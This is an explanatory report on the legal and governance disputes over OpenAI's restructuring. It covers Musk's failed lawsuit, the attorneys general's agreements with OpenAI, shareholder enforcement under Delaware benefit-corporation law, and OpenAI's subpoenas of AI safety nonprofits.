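The January order quotes the most important of the many internal documents produced in discovery. The founders had agreed in writing that "safety should be a first-class requirement" and that the foundation would own the technology. Brockman and Altman later assured Musk that they remained committed to the nonprofit. After that, in November 2017, Brockman wrote in his private notes that if they became a for-profit three months later, "then it was a lie". He also wrote that it would be "pretty morally bankrupt" to convert OpenAI without Musk.

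Two documents relate more directly to the safeguards that Encode had wanted to protect. In February 2022, more than two years before the restructuring that Encode opposed, Altman shared restructuring plans with Microsoft, and one objective was to remove the nonprofit from formal control. The capped-profit structure was also a weaker restraint than its name suggested, because OpenAI had set the profit cap of its first for-profit company above $250 billion, and the charity would receive no residual returns until investors had made that much.

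AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported that former board members Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley told jurors about the 2023 decision to fire Altman. Gerrit De Vynck of The Washington Post told Bennett and Holmes of PBS that former board members and executives repeated in court their claims that Altman was manipulative and had a pattern of lying. Unlike the similar accusation in the former employees' rejected brief, this testimony was evidence, and OpenAI's lawyers could challenge it by questioning the witnesses.

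Musk's own record on safety also came out. Joshua Achiam, who worked on safety at OpenAI, had warned him at a staff meeting that racing to build AGI could be unsafe, and Musk had called him a jackass. The Ringer (2026) reported that Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, gave Achiam a custom-made award to commemorate the exchange.

Gonzalez Rogers excluded as hearsay a former OpenAI executive's social media posts about why he had left in May 2024. She let OpenAI's witnesses mention their negotiations with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, but not that neither had objected to the restructuring. Most of what jurors heard concerned money, control and honesty. It was useful for judging who could restrain OpenAI, but not much help in judging whether its models were dangerous.

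### The verdict and the calendar

On Monday 18 May, the nine jurors decided unanimously that Musk had sued too late. They began deliberating at 8:30 in the morning, and at 10:23 the courtroom deputy handed the judge a note during a hearing on what OpenAI might have to pay, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

The jury was advisory, so Gonzalez Rogers could have rejected its view. She adopted it at once, said a substantial amount of evidence supported it, and dismissed the claims. The claim against Microsoft failed along with the charitable trust claim.

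A statute of limitations sets the deadline for bringing a claim. Musk had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. He argued that time began to run only when he discovered the wrong, but under that rule it also runs from when he should have discovered it. He sued on 5 August 2024, so the main question was how much he knew, or should have known, by 5 August 2021. The dates below come mostly from the January order.

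| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2017 | Musk begins to feel that his co-founders are tricking him, by his own later testimony, and stops his quarterly donations of $5 million |
| August 2018 | Altman sends Musk draft terms for a for-profit company; Musk does not reply |
| March 2019 | Altman sends Musk a draft announcement of the company; Musk later asks him to make clear that he has no financial interest in it |
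| July 2019 | Microsoft publicly announces a $1 billion investment |
| September 2020 | Musk makes his last payment, towards office rent, and writes publicly that OpenAI is "essentially captured by Microsoft" |
| **5 August 2021** | **Cut-off for the charitable trust claim** |
| **5 August 2022** | **Cut-off for the unjust enrichment claim** |
| January 2023 | Microsoft agrees to invest another $10 billion; Musk dates his discovery of the wrong to this year |
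| 5 August 2024 | Musk sues |

Musk answered that OpenAI had changed gradually and had told him only part of what it was doing. Altman wrote to him in March 2019 that investors in the new company "should never expect a profit". The judge saw no evidence that Altman had told Musk how high the profit cap was or disclosed that OpenAI had moved substantially all of its intellectual property out of the charity. She let a jury decide the question because of those gaps. Musk testified that his suspicion grew in three phases, the last of which began around 2022.

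He had a point, because someone can know that a charity owns a business without knowing that the business has absorbed nearly everything the charity had. But the September 2020 post was difficult to explain away, because Musk wrote it eleven months before the cut-off, and a donor who believes that an outside company has captured his charity has good reason to investigate. According to De Vynck, Musk also testified that he had read only the first page of some documents sent to him. That may well be true, but it did not help him, because the deadline also depended on what he should have discovered. The jurors gave no reasons, so nobody can be sure which evidence persuaded them.

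### What the jury did not decide

The jurors needed to answer only two of the eight questions on the verdict form. They made no finding on whether Musk's donations created a charitable trust, whether OpenAI broke its terms or whether anyone was unjustly enriched. MLex's *Jury in Musk, OpenAI trial files verdict form with US court* (2026) wrongly summarised the verdict as a finding that OpenAI did not breach the trust.

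Both sides also claimed too much. Musk complained on X that the judge and jury had ruled only on a "calendar technicality", and he was right that they had not decided the merits. But he also said that Altman and Brockman had undoubtedly stolen a charity and that the only question was when, as quoted in The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026), and no jury had found that.

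William Savitt, OpenAI's lead trial lawyer, called the decision substantive and said Musk had held back his claims to use as a weapon against a competitor he could not beat in the market. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) also quotes him as saying that the jurors had found Musk's stories to be "stories, not facts". The jurors did reject Musk's account of when he learned what had happened, but they were not asked about his motives and never decided whether OpenAI had stayed true to its mission.

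### The appeal

Musk promised to appeal to the Ninth Circuit, arguing that the outcome set a precedent for looting charities. But a trial verdict sets no precedent, and a decision that one donor sued too late would do little to help a charity whose donors sued on time.

A losing party usually cannot appeal until the trial court has dealt with every claim, and the antitrust claims and OpenAI's counterclaims were still pending. Molo said he would ask for permission to appeal sooner. In late May 2026 the appeal was therefore only planned, despite The Decoder's headline that Musk "appeals".

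Appeals judges normally overturn a factual finding only when it is clearly wrong, and the date Musk learned of the alleged breach is a question of fact. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reported that Gonzalez Rogers suggested an appeal would be difficult for this reason. An appeal based on a legal error, such as a faulty jury instruction, would have a better chance, but The Ringer reported no sign of one and noted that both sides had agreed to the verdict form in advance. The exclusion of Russell's fourth opinion would be a poor ground for appeal, because the danger of AI has no bearing on when Musk should have sued.

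### An ally with his own interests

Safety advocates did not choose Musk as the plaintiff, and few other private people could have taken his place. OpenAI (2025) had argued that even he lacked standing to enforce a charitable trust. Gonzalez Rogers disagreed in January, holding that a donor who creates such a trust may sue to enforce it, even if the money passed through an intermediary fund. A future donor to an AI nonprofit can cite her reasoning. Musk could also afford years of discovery, and no advocacy group of LASST's size could have. James Rubinowitz, who teaches at Cardozo School of Law, told Piedmont Exedra that although OpenAI had won, the worst evidence about its governance was now permanently public.

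Musk's business interests weakened the safety case. The judge admitted evidence about his AI company, xAI, because Musk's credibility and financial incentives were at issue, so OpenAI could present a dispute about a charity as an attack by a competitor. In 2025 Musk had also led investors who offered $97 billion for the nonprofit's assets, which fit poorly with his argument that profit and AGI should be kept apart. OpenAI also used the lawsuit to subpoena advocacy groups, including some that had no part in it.

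Missing the filing deadline did the most harm. Musk had asked the court to unwind the for-profit company, remove Altman and Brockman, and return up to $150 billion to the nonprofit. Unwinding the company might have restored much of the control that Encode wanted to preserve. Musk lost that chance because of what he personally had read, written and ignored between 2017 and 2021, mostly before any of the advocates were involved. The finding that he sued too late does not bind the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who were not parties to the case and whose power to protect a charity does not depend on when one of its donors became suspicious.

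## Who can challenge the restructuring of an AI company?

Musk lost because he sued too late, but most people could not have sued OpenAI over its restructuring. A charity has no shareholders to police its managers, and the public it serves usually cannot sue to enforce its purpose. American law leaves enforcement mainly to state attorneys general, so safety advocates spent much of 2025 trying to persuade two of them.

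### Who may enforce a charity's purpose

OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation with assets in California, so it answers to officials in both states. In *Oberly v. Kirby*, the precedent Encode had relied on, the Delaware Supreme Court put the burden of protecting a charity's beneficiaries on the attorney general. California's attorney general has primary responsibility for supervising charities, including out-of-state charities that do business or hold assets there. The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI cites that power.

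A few other people can sometimes sue. In *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians and Surgeons* (1964), the California Supreme Court let a minority of a college's trustees sue their colleagues for abandoning its charitable purpose. A dissenting director of OpenAI's nonprofit might try the same, but dissenters have not stayed on its board long. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley left soon after voting to fire Altman in 2023.

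A donor can sue if the gift created a charitable trust, as Gonzalez Rogers held in January 2026. Some courts also allow suits by people with a special interest, meaning a stake in the charity that the general public does not share. Residents of a charitable nursing home might have one if the managers planned to close it. A special interest is much harder to show when the charity exists to benefit all of humanity.

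In California, the attorney general can also let a private person, called a relator, sue in the state's name. Musk and his co-plaintiff Shivon Zilis applied for this status, but the attorney general's office refused. In the refusal, quoted in MLex's *California AG refuses Musk requests to sue Altman, OpenAI* (2025), supervising deputy attorney general Caitlin Noble wrote that Musk appeared to want the charitable assets for his own use, whereas a relator generally has no personal stake in the outcome. OpenAI's lawyers sent the decision to the federal court the next day in a *Statement of Recent Decision* (2025). Musk's side asked the office to reconsider, but MLex's *Musk won't get do-over on California AG joining suit against OpenAI* (2025) reported in June that the office had declined.

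An advocacy group with no AI business would have fit Noble's rule better than Musk did, but it would still have needed the attorney general's permission to sue and the money to fight OpenAI in court. LASST and Encode had no seat on OpenAI's board and no donation whose terms they could enforce, so it made more sense for them to press the officials who already had the power to act.

Anyone can write to an attorney general at any time, without representing an injured client. An attorney general can demand documents and hire financial advisers, which a small nonprofit could not easily do. But the letter-writers can't see the evidence or join the negotiations, and they usually can't appeal if the attorney general does nothing.

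### The campaign of 2025

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, began reviewing OpenAI's restructuring plan in October 2024. The Markup (2025) reported that OpenAI's competitor Meta wrote to California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, that December, urging him to stop the conversion. Meta warned that other startups might copy OpenAI and use a charity's tax status until they began to make money.

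On 9 April 2025 a coalition of about sixty nonprofits and labour advocates petitioned Bonta. Bloomberg Law's *Block OpenAI For-Profit Conversion, California Petitioners Urge* (2025) reported that the San Francisco Foundation and LatinoProsperity led the coalition and that a formal petition would oblige Bonta to respond. The San Francisco Foundation's *Petition to Attorney General re OpenAI* (2025) asked him to sue, halt the restructuring and move the charity's assets to one or more independent nonprofits.

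Not For Private Gain instead wanted OpenAI's existing nonprofit to stay in charge of the company, because no other charity could influence the development of AGI so directly. Its letter to Bonta and Jennings, dated 17 April, became public on 23 April. According to Obsolete's *OpenAI Alums, Nobel Laureates Urge Regulators to Save Company's Nonprofit Structure*, the main authors were Sunny Gandhi of Encode, Tyler Whitmer of LASST and Page Hedley, a lawyer who had worked at OpenAI. Goldman (2025), in *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG*, counted more than thirty signatories, nine of them former OpenAI employees. The signatories included the Nobel laureates Geoffrey Hinton, Oliver Hart and Joseph Stiglitz, and several professors of corporate law.

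Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* (2025) starts from the purpose stated in OpenAI's certificate of incorporation, which is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. The signatories argued that building AGI was only a means to that end. They quoted Greg Brockman, who said in 2019 that OpenAI's true mission was for AGI to go well, whoever built it. Under *Oberly*, a charity's directors have no legal power to take an action that clearly threatens its purpose. The signatories argued that giving up control of a leading AI company was such an action.

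The signatories agreed with Encode that no price could make up for the loss of control, and cited *Holt* for the rule that a charity must use donations for the purpose they were given for. They compared OpenAI to a charity for nuclear safety that sold control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 and spent the money on other good causes. They also cited a 2002 case in which Pennsylvania's attorney general sued to stop the Hershey school trust from selling its controlling stake in the chocolate company. The court found that even a premium for control would not be enough. That ruling doesn't bind California or Delaware, but it gave Bonta and Jennings an example of an attorney general blocking a sale of control.

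The letter also appealed to the officials' interest in keeping their own authority. An attorney general supervises charities but has no comparable power over ordinary companies. As long as the nonprofit managed OpenAI's business, Bonta and Jennings could police the business through their power over the nonprofit's directors. Under the proposed plan they would lose that power, and only shareholders could sue if the company neglected its mission.

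OpenAI's main defence was that it needed investors' money to compete. This was a serious argument, since OpenAI had long maintained in its Charter that it must be at the cutting edge to have any influence over AGI. The signatories replied that OpenAI differed from its competitors chiefly in its legal duty to put humanity first, so there was little reason to prefer that it win the race if it gave up that duty. They also pointed out that OpenAI had never explained why a simpler share structure required an end to nonprofit control. That answered the case for ending nonprofit control better than the case for removing the profit caps, because removing the caps would make the company easier to invest in.

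The signatories asked Bonta and Jennings to put thirteen questions to OpenAI and to stop the plan. They wanted to keep six safeguards:

- priority for the mission over profit
- a duty to the mission that the attorneys general could enforce
- caps on investors' profits
- a board with an independent majority
- nonprofit ownership of AGI
- the Charter's promise to stop competing with a safer project and assist it

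They also wanted the nonprofit's board to have its own staff and budget, and asked for the removal of any director who had undermined the integrity of the board's decision on the restructuring.

On 5 May, twelve days after the letter became public, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control. The for-profit company would still become a public benefit corporation and would drop its profit caps. OpenAI said it made the decision after "hearing from civic leaders" and talking to both attorneys general (ProMarket, 2025). According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI to File Scaled-Back Restructuring That Keeps Nonprofit in Charge*, Altman said the compromise worked well enough for investors to keep funding the company.

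### Why control was not enough

The coalition wrote again on 12 May. Not For Private Gain (2025) called the announcement a possible step in the right direction, but argued that "control" could mean very little in a public benefit corporation.

In the old structure, the company's operating agreement put the mission ahead of profit, and the nonprofit ran the company through a manager it wholly owned. A controlling shareholder has much less power. It can elect directors, sometimes remove them, and vote on the largest transactions, but it does not manage the business. The directors it elects must balance the mission against shareholders' interests. If the nonprofit removed a director for favouring profit, the replacement would owe the same duties and might feel bound to make the same choice.

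The coalition therefore asked the states to require a clause in the new company's certificate of incorporation putting the mission above every other interest. To enforce the clause, it proposed that either the nonprofit get the power to fire the company's directors and executives or OpenAI set up other oversight at least as strong as the attorneys general already provided.

OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), sent to Bonta on 15 May, accused the San Francisco Foundation's coalition of "serious misconceptions" about the company's charitable focus. The consumer group Public Citizen later urged both states, in its *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings*, to reject a plan that would give the nonprofit a $100 billion stake.

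### The agreements with California and Delaware

California and OpenAI signed their agreement on 27 October 2025, and Delaware Attorney General Jennings issued a Statement of No Objection the next day. Both states agreed, on conditions, not to oppose the restructuring, but neither declared that it was good for the charity. The table draws on the California agreement and on the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). "The company" means the new public benefit corporation.

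| Subject | Main terms |
|---|---|
| Safety decisions | On safety and security issues, the company's directors must consider only the mission and may not consider shareholders' financial interests |
| Safety and Security Committee | It remains a committee of the nonprofit and can require safeguards or halt a release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release |
| Committee chair | The chair sits on the nonprofit's board but not the company's, and may attend all of the company's board meetings |
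| Company directors | The nonprofit alone appoints them and can remove them; under the California agreement, a majority must be independent |
| Separate directors | Within a year, at least two of the nonprofit's directors, including the committee chair, must have no seat on the company's board |
| Major changes | Under the California agreement, the company needs the nonprofit's written approval to change its mission or sell material assets |
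| Notice | California gets 21 days' notice before the nonprofit consents to a change of control, a new company mission or a material cut in its own rights; Delaware also gets advance notice of significant governance changes |
| Monitoring | California's officials can meet members of the nonprofit's board twice a year and senior company staff every quarter; the company must publish a progress report every year |
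| Disputes | The San Francisco Superior Court resolves disputes under the California agreement |

The rule on safety decisions is the most important term. It replaces the usual duty to balance the mission against other interests with a duty to the mission alone, and OpenAI had to write it into the company's certificate of incorporation. The committee's power to halt a release gives the nonprofit a practical way to act on the rule.

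The agreements also made enforcement easier. An attorney general can now point to a specific broken promise, such as a missing annual report, without having to prove that directors breached a general duty. The notice period gives California three weeks to prepare a lawsuit, with expert help at the nonprofit's expense, but it does not give the state a veto. The state's promise not to object also depends on OpenAI having supplied complete and accurate information.

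Some of the terms are weaker than they first appear. The nonprofit keeps its special rights only while it holds a special class of shares, and its own board can decide to give them up. The coalition found a rule in the company's certificate that lets other shareholders remove the company's directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any twelve months.

The Charter's promise to stop competing with a safer project is weaker still. The California agreement requires the company to publish the Charter and describes it as the principles the company will use to carry out its mission. But the coalition Not For Private Gain explained in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) that OpenAI would have to put the promise in the company's certificate to make it legally binding, and had not done so. Even if it had, the promise's vague wording would make it hard for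 an attorney general to enforce. The summary of 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, an interview with Whitmer, therefore goes too far in calling the promise binding.

### What the coalition did not get

The coalition won a lot compared with the December 2024 plan, but most of the safeguards it had tried to keep ended up weaker than they were under OpenAI's previous structure.

The mission now takes priority only on safety and security. On everything else, the company's directors may weigh it against profit. Not For Private Gain gave lobbying as an example of where the mission and profit might conflict. A company that spent heavily to defeat an AI safety law could argue that the spending was a commercial decision, not a safety one.

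The nonprofit also lost its exclusive right to govern AGI. Under the old arrangement, Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology excluded AGI, so the nonprofit could have decided not to sell it. Microsoft's rights now run to 2032 and include AGI, according to 80,000 Hours. Whitmer called this a "poignant loss". The coalition conceded that nonprofit control of AGI would have been hard to reconcile with OpenAI's hopes of listing on a stock exchange.

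Whether the nonprofit lost money is harder to judge. It received 26% of the company, worth about $130 billion, compared with a reported stake of about 2% in 2023. But under the old structure it also had the right to all profits above the investors' caps. If OpenAI becomes a very successful ordinary company, 26% is probably the better deal. If AGI produces the enormous wealth that Altman has predicted, the old right could have been worth far more. OpenAI also gave the nonprofit a warrant for more shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within fifteen years. The coalition worried that the warrant would give the nonprofit a reason to favour speed over caution.

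The states let the nonprofit and the company keep almost identical boards. In November 2025 all but one of the nonprofit's directors also sat on the company's board, and the agreements require only one more separate director within a year. The shared directors must therefore consider shareholders' interests as members of the company's board, while supervising themselves on behalf of humanity as members of the nonprofit's. The California agreement requires annual training on these duties, which the company's compliance officer and outside lawyers will provide.

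The Safety and Security Committee had four part-time members and no permanent staff when Whitmer gave his interview. He thought they might not dare to block a product worth billions. Robert Weissman of Public Citizen went further, telling The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the business. The board's firing of Altman in 2023 counts against "never", but he was back within days, which supports Weissman's larger point that legal control achieves little if directors cannot withstand pressure from staff and investors.

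Not For Private Gain concluded that the restructuring "plainly does not advance" OpenAI's charitable mission but was a substantial improvement on the first plan.

### Did the advocates change the plan?

LASST tells donors that its work "helped convince" OpenAI to drop its original proposal and keep nonprofit control. The timing fits, since the reversal came less than two weeks after the coalition's letter. OpenAI also credited civic leaders as well as the attorneys general. But OpenAI faced several other pressures to change course.

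The states had been reviewing the plan for months. Jennings began her review six months before the letter, and her office hired outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis. The Delaware Department of Justice attributes the May reversal to "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and Bonta, and its announcement mentions no advocacy group. Officials also like to take credit, but unlike the coalition, they could sue to stop the restructuring.

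Musk had also made nonprofit control more attractive to OpenAI's management. After he bid for the nonprofit's assets in February 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was considering giving the nonprofit special voting rights to fend off a takeover, a report the coalition cited in its letter of 12 May. So OpenAI was apparently considering a form of nonprofit control two months before Bonta and Jennings heard from the coalition. Gonzalez Rogers's ruling in March made it riskier to end the nonprofit's control.

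Investors are a less convincing explanation for the reversal, because they had wanted less nonprofit control. But they help explain why OpenAI compromised quickly. Its $40 billion funding round had a year-end deadline, and a court fight with two states could have taken years. It also helped that investors could accept the compromise, which removed the profit caps and gave them ordinary shares.

Other groups were also campaigning. The San Francisco Foundation's petition had about twice as many backers as the coalition's letter, and Public Citizen had been pressing the matter for longer. Even if public pressure was decisive, LASST could claim credit for only part of it.

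The terms agreed between May and October are better evidence of the coalition's influence. In May OpenAI promised only "control". The coalition explained why that was not enough and asked for a clause in the certificate of incorporation that put the mission first. By October OpenAI had accepted such a clause for safety decisions. The coalition had also asked for the Charter, which a lawyer in Jennings's office called one of the key concessions the office had won. But experienced state lawyers could have spotted the same gaps without the coalition's help.

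Whitmer made a more modest claim in his interview. He thought public support had given the attorneys general "wind at their back" against a rich opponent. That is plausible, and LASST's "helped convince" is defensible if it means LASST was one of many contributors. Showing that LASST played a larger role would require evidence from inside the two offices, such as a draft term that an official borrowed from the coalition's letters.

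### Challenges after the agreements

The day after the restructuring closed, Musk's lawyer Marc Toberoff said that the attorneys general could not "sanitize OpenAI's unlawful conduct" with a hasty deal, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025). Musk could continue his lawsuit because the California agreement does not decide anyone's rights in other litigation. His request to unwind the for-profit company failed with the rest of his claims in May 2026.

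In April 2026, weeks before the trial, OpenAI itself asked Bonta and Jennings to investigate Musk for "improper and anti-competitive behavior" in his efforts against the restructuring, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Calls for Investigation Into Musk by California, Delaware* (2026).

### When shareholders can sue

The new structure gave one more group a route to court. Section 367 of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* lets only shareholders enforce the directors' duty to balance profit against other interests, and only if they own enough shares on the day they sue:

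- In a private company, they must own at least 2% of the outstanding shares, alone or together.
- In a company listed on a national stock exchange, they need 2% or shares worth at least $2 million, whichever is less.

If investors valued OpenAI at $800 billion, shareholders would need about 2% of its stock, worth $16 billion, to sue while it remained private. Only the nonprofit, Microsoft and a few very large investors could reach that threshold alone, and the nonprofit's directors would mostly be suing themselves.

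After a stock market listing, $2 million of shares would be enough to sue. That is 0.00025% of an $800 billion company, and one eight-thousandth of the threshold while the company is private. An advocacy group could organise two hundred people with $10,000 of shares each, or a single wealthy donor could buy the whole stake.

A derivative suit, which is brought on the company's behalf, must also meet the ordinary rules for such suits. One of these generally requires the plaintiff to have owned shares at the time of the disputed decision, so activists could not wait for a dangerous release and then buy shares.

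Winning would also be difficult. Under section 365 of the Delaware Code, directors satisfy the balancing duty if their decision is informed, disinterested and not so bad that no person of sound judgment would approve it. A board that read a safety report, discussed it and released the model anyway would probably satisfy this duty. In May 2025 Not For Private Gain wrote that no reported case had enforced a company's public benefit under this law, which was then more than a decade old. A lower threshold would also help shareholders who want more profit, because the directors must weigh their interests too.

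OpenAI's clause on safety decisions could give shareholders a better case. It gives directors no competing interests to balance, so they could not defend a risky release by citing its expected revenue. Whitmer thought shareholders with 2% of the stock now had a better chance of winning such a suit. A smaller shareholder might plausibly argue that the 2% rule does not apply, since section 367 covers only suits to enforce the balancing duty, but a court could also treat the clause as part of that duty.

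### How xAI dropped its public benefit status

All these protections assume that the company remains a public benefit corporation, and Musk's own AI company, xAI, did not remain one. It was formed in 2023 as a benefit corporation in Nevada, so Delaware's section 367 never applied to it. According to The Decoder, Nevada required it to have an outsider assess its effect on society and the environment each year and publish a report.

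xAI later gave up its status as a public benefit corporation, as LASST found in Nevada's corporate filings. MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*, which relayed a CNBC report, dated the change to May 2024, when Musk was in a legal fight with OpenAI over OpenAI's commitment to the public. Almost a year later, OpenAI, a direct competitor, had apparently missed the change and was still citing xAI as an example of the form it planned to adopt.

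LASST concluded that public benefit status is not a robust way to make AI companies safe. That is fair for an ordinary public benefit corporation, since its owners can abandon the status. OpenAI would find it harder to do so quietly, because it needs the nonprofit's written approval to change the company's mission, and the nonprofit must warn California before approving a change. xAI's owners faced no comparable check, and in May 2026 Musk announced that xAI would cease to exist as a separate company and become part of SpaceX (Bernama, *Musk Says xAI to No Longer Operate as Separate Company*, 2026).

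## What do advocates risk when they enter a case?

An advocacy group that files an amicus brief or writes to an attorney general is not a party to the case, so it normally owes the other side nothing, whoever wins, but it can still face heavy legal costs. In 2025 OpenAI used *Musk v. OpenAI* to demand documents from nonprofits that had criticised its restructuring. Field (2025), in *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI — then the subpoenas came*, reported that at least seven had received subpoenas, including Encode, LASST, The Midas Project, the San Francisco Foundation, the campaign group Ekō, the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity and the Future of Life Institute, which works to reduce large-scale risks from AI.

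### How a subpoena reaches an outsider

In federal court, a party's lawyer can subpoena documents without asking a judge first, even from people or groups with no role in the lawsuit. The documents must be relevant to a claim or defence in the case.

OpenAI's grounds for questioning outsiders came from its counterclaims. In April 2025 it countersued Musk over his attacks on the company, including what it called a "fake takeover bid" (OpenAI, 2025). On 12 August Gonzalez Rogers refused to dismiss the claim that Musk had run a years-long harassment campaign, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Loses Court Bid to Dismiss OpenAI's Harassment Claim* (2025). A week later, a process server knocked on the door of Tyler Johnston, founder of The Midas Project. If Musk had secretly paid nonprofits to attack OpenAI, proof would have supported the company's harassment claim.

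The simplest way to resist a subpoena for documents is to send a written objection. The other side must then negotiate, drop the request or ask a judge to enforce it. A recipient can also ask a judge to quash (cancel) the subpoena. A 2026 federal decision on FindLaw lists the grounds, which include too little time to comply, a demand for privileged material and undue burden. A judge can also issue a protective order, for example to limit who sees the documents.

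*Benjamin Mann motion to quash deposition subpoena* (2025) shows how an outsider might fight a subpoena. Plaintiffs in another case against OpenAI wanted testimony from Mann, a former OpenAI researcher who co-founded Anthropic. His lawyers argued that he had no unique information and that the plaintiffs had not tried to get the same information from OpenAI. A nonprofit could similarly argue that OpenAI should look for evidence about Musk in Musk's own files.

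### What OpenAI asked for

OpenAI subpoenaed both Encode and its general counsel, Nathan Calvin. *OpenAI #15*, a post by Zvi Mowshowitz on the newsletter thezvi, reprints the nine requests. Six concerned Musk, Meta or bids for OpenAI, including whether Musk had helped found Encode or given it money. OpenAI said it asked about Meta because Musk had tried to enlist Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, in his bid. Malay Mail (2025) reported that Zuckerberg had not joined.

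The other three requests were not limited to Musk or any competitor:

- all of Encode's funding sources, with the amount and date of each contribution
- all documents and communications about OpenAI's governance or structure, or any change to it
- all documents and communications about SB 53, a California AI safety bill, or its potential impact on OpenAI

Calvin said the demand covered his private messages with legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. The legislature was still debating SB 53 at the time.

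OpenAI reportedly asked LASST about two other California bills: SB 1047, an AI safety bill the governor had vetoed in 2024, and AB 501, which might have blocked the restructuring. The subpoena to The Midas Project did not mention SB 53, but it demanded the names of all the group's funders and everything it had on OpenAI's governance. Johnston said this amounted to asking for a list of every journalist, congressional office, former employee and member of the public his group had talked to about the restructuring.

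### Was OpenAI investigating Musk or intimidating critics?

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called the subpoenas a routine way to gather facts. He said Encode had supported Musk in court without fully disclosing its funding, and OpenAI wanted to know whether Encode was working with anyone who had a competing commercial interest. Other groups, some newly formed, had campaigned in support of Musk's opposition to the restructuring, he said. He defended the demand for "all" documents on SB 53 by saying that lawyers normally start with broad wording and then negotiate, and he denied that OpenAI had opposed the bill. Ann O'Leary, an OpenAI attorney quoted by The Decoder, said the company was trying to expose conflicts of interest and that its critics kept dodging questions about their funding.

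OpenAI had some reason to be suspicious. Musk was suing it while running a competitor, and Meta had urged California to stop the restructuring. Jaan Tallinn, whose grant-making process had recommended money for Encode, was an early investor in Anthropic. But the Survival and Flourishing Fund publishes those recommendations, so OpenAI could have learned about them without a subpoena.

Calvin accused OpenAI of using its fight with Musk as a pretext to intimidate critics. He said Musk had never funded Encode or spoken to its staff, and that OpenAI might have been able to claim good faith if it had asked only about Musk. He also objected that a sheriff's deputy had brought the subpoena to his home at dinnertime. Kwon replied that deputies often work part-time as process servers and that, as he understood it, someone had phoned Calvin to arrange the visit.

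Johnston suspected that OpenAI wanted to bury his group, The Midas Project, in paperwork just before the attorneys general made their decisions. He also rejected Kwon's suggestion that the group had suddenly appeared after Musk sued. In a reply quoted by Futurism, he said it was 19 months old and had criticised Musk's management of xAI even more harshly than it had criticised OpenAI. That puts its start around March 2024. Because this was five months before Musk's federal suit but only weeks after an earlier suit that Musk later dropped, the timing is weak evidence for or against a connection.

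Michael Page, a former litigator, made the most detailed legal argument against the subpoenas. He had worked at OpenAI and later helped with the Not For Private Gain letter, so he was not a neutral observer. Page accepted that the counterclaims entitled OpenAI to evidence of harassment by Musk if its requests were narrow and had a factual basis, but he thought these requests were neither narrow nor factually grounded. He said that it was highly unusual to subpoena a nonprofit for filing an amicus brief, and that LASST, The Midas Project and Ekō had not even filed one. The groups had, however, all campaigned against the restructuring.

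Page overstated two points. LASST had helped write Encode's brief, so it was closer to the case than he implied. He also said that OpenAI could have found Encode's funding information in the brief, but funding disclosures in briefs usually cover who paid for the brief, not all of a group's donors. But he was right that the requests were too broad, because OpenAI could have investigated a possible secret alliance with Musk without asking for every document about SB 53.

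The San Francisco Foundation's experience also counts against OpenAI's explanation. Judith Bell, the foundation's chief impact officer, told Field that its staff had met OpenAI's representatives months earlier and told them the foundation had no financial or other relationship with Musk. OpenAI did not have to take that denial on trust, but its subpoena went well beyond checking it by asking for everything the foundation had about OpenAI's structure.

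Some of the criticism came from inside OpenAI. Joshua Achiam, its head of mission alignment, wrote that "this doesn't seem great" and warned against becoming "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one". He said he might be risking his career by speaking up. He agreed that Musk was out to get OpenAI, but thought the company could fight him using what was already public.

The journalist Timothy Lee said he had covered such cases for twenty years and had never heard of a company behaving this way. He also suggested a less sinister explanation, that OpenAI had hired aggressive lawyers and failed to supervise them. That could explain the original wording, but Kwon kept defending the requests after the groups made them public.

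### What the court decided

In late August 2025, a magistrate judge handling evidence disputes blocked further discovery into Musk's $97.4 billion bid and any role Meta had played in it. *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role* (Koenig, 2025) reported that this discovery would have to wait. Field quotes a judge, probably the same one, who was reconsidering an earlier decision after seeing how much discovery OpenAI was "attempting to drive through this opening".

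The ruling supported the nonprofits' complaint that OpenAI was asking for too much, but it did not decide whether any of them had to comply. Encode had already objected in writing. It refused to hand over any documents because Musk did not fund it, and OpenAI did not respond, according to *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law* (Goldman, 2025). Kwon later said that the two sides' lawyers had been civil, that Encode's lawyer had denied having some of the material and refused the other requests, and that discovery was now closed. OpenAI apparently never asked a judge to enforce the subpoena. Encode therefore kept its files, but other nonprofits gained no precedent against similar requests.

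Since then, no court document or ruling appears to have shown that Musk funded or directed the groups' campaigns against the restructuring. He did give the Future of Life Institute $10 million for AI safety research in 2015. Because Encode withheld its documents, the lack of proof does not completely rule out a connection. But OpenAI could also demand Musk's own records, where any payments should have appeared.

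### The cost to small organisations

Encode, which had three full-time employees, found lawyers who worked for free. Calvin said this saved it thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. The Midas Project had one employee, Johnston, and had taken in less than $75,000 the previous year. A legal bill of $20,000 would have used up more than a quarter of that.

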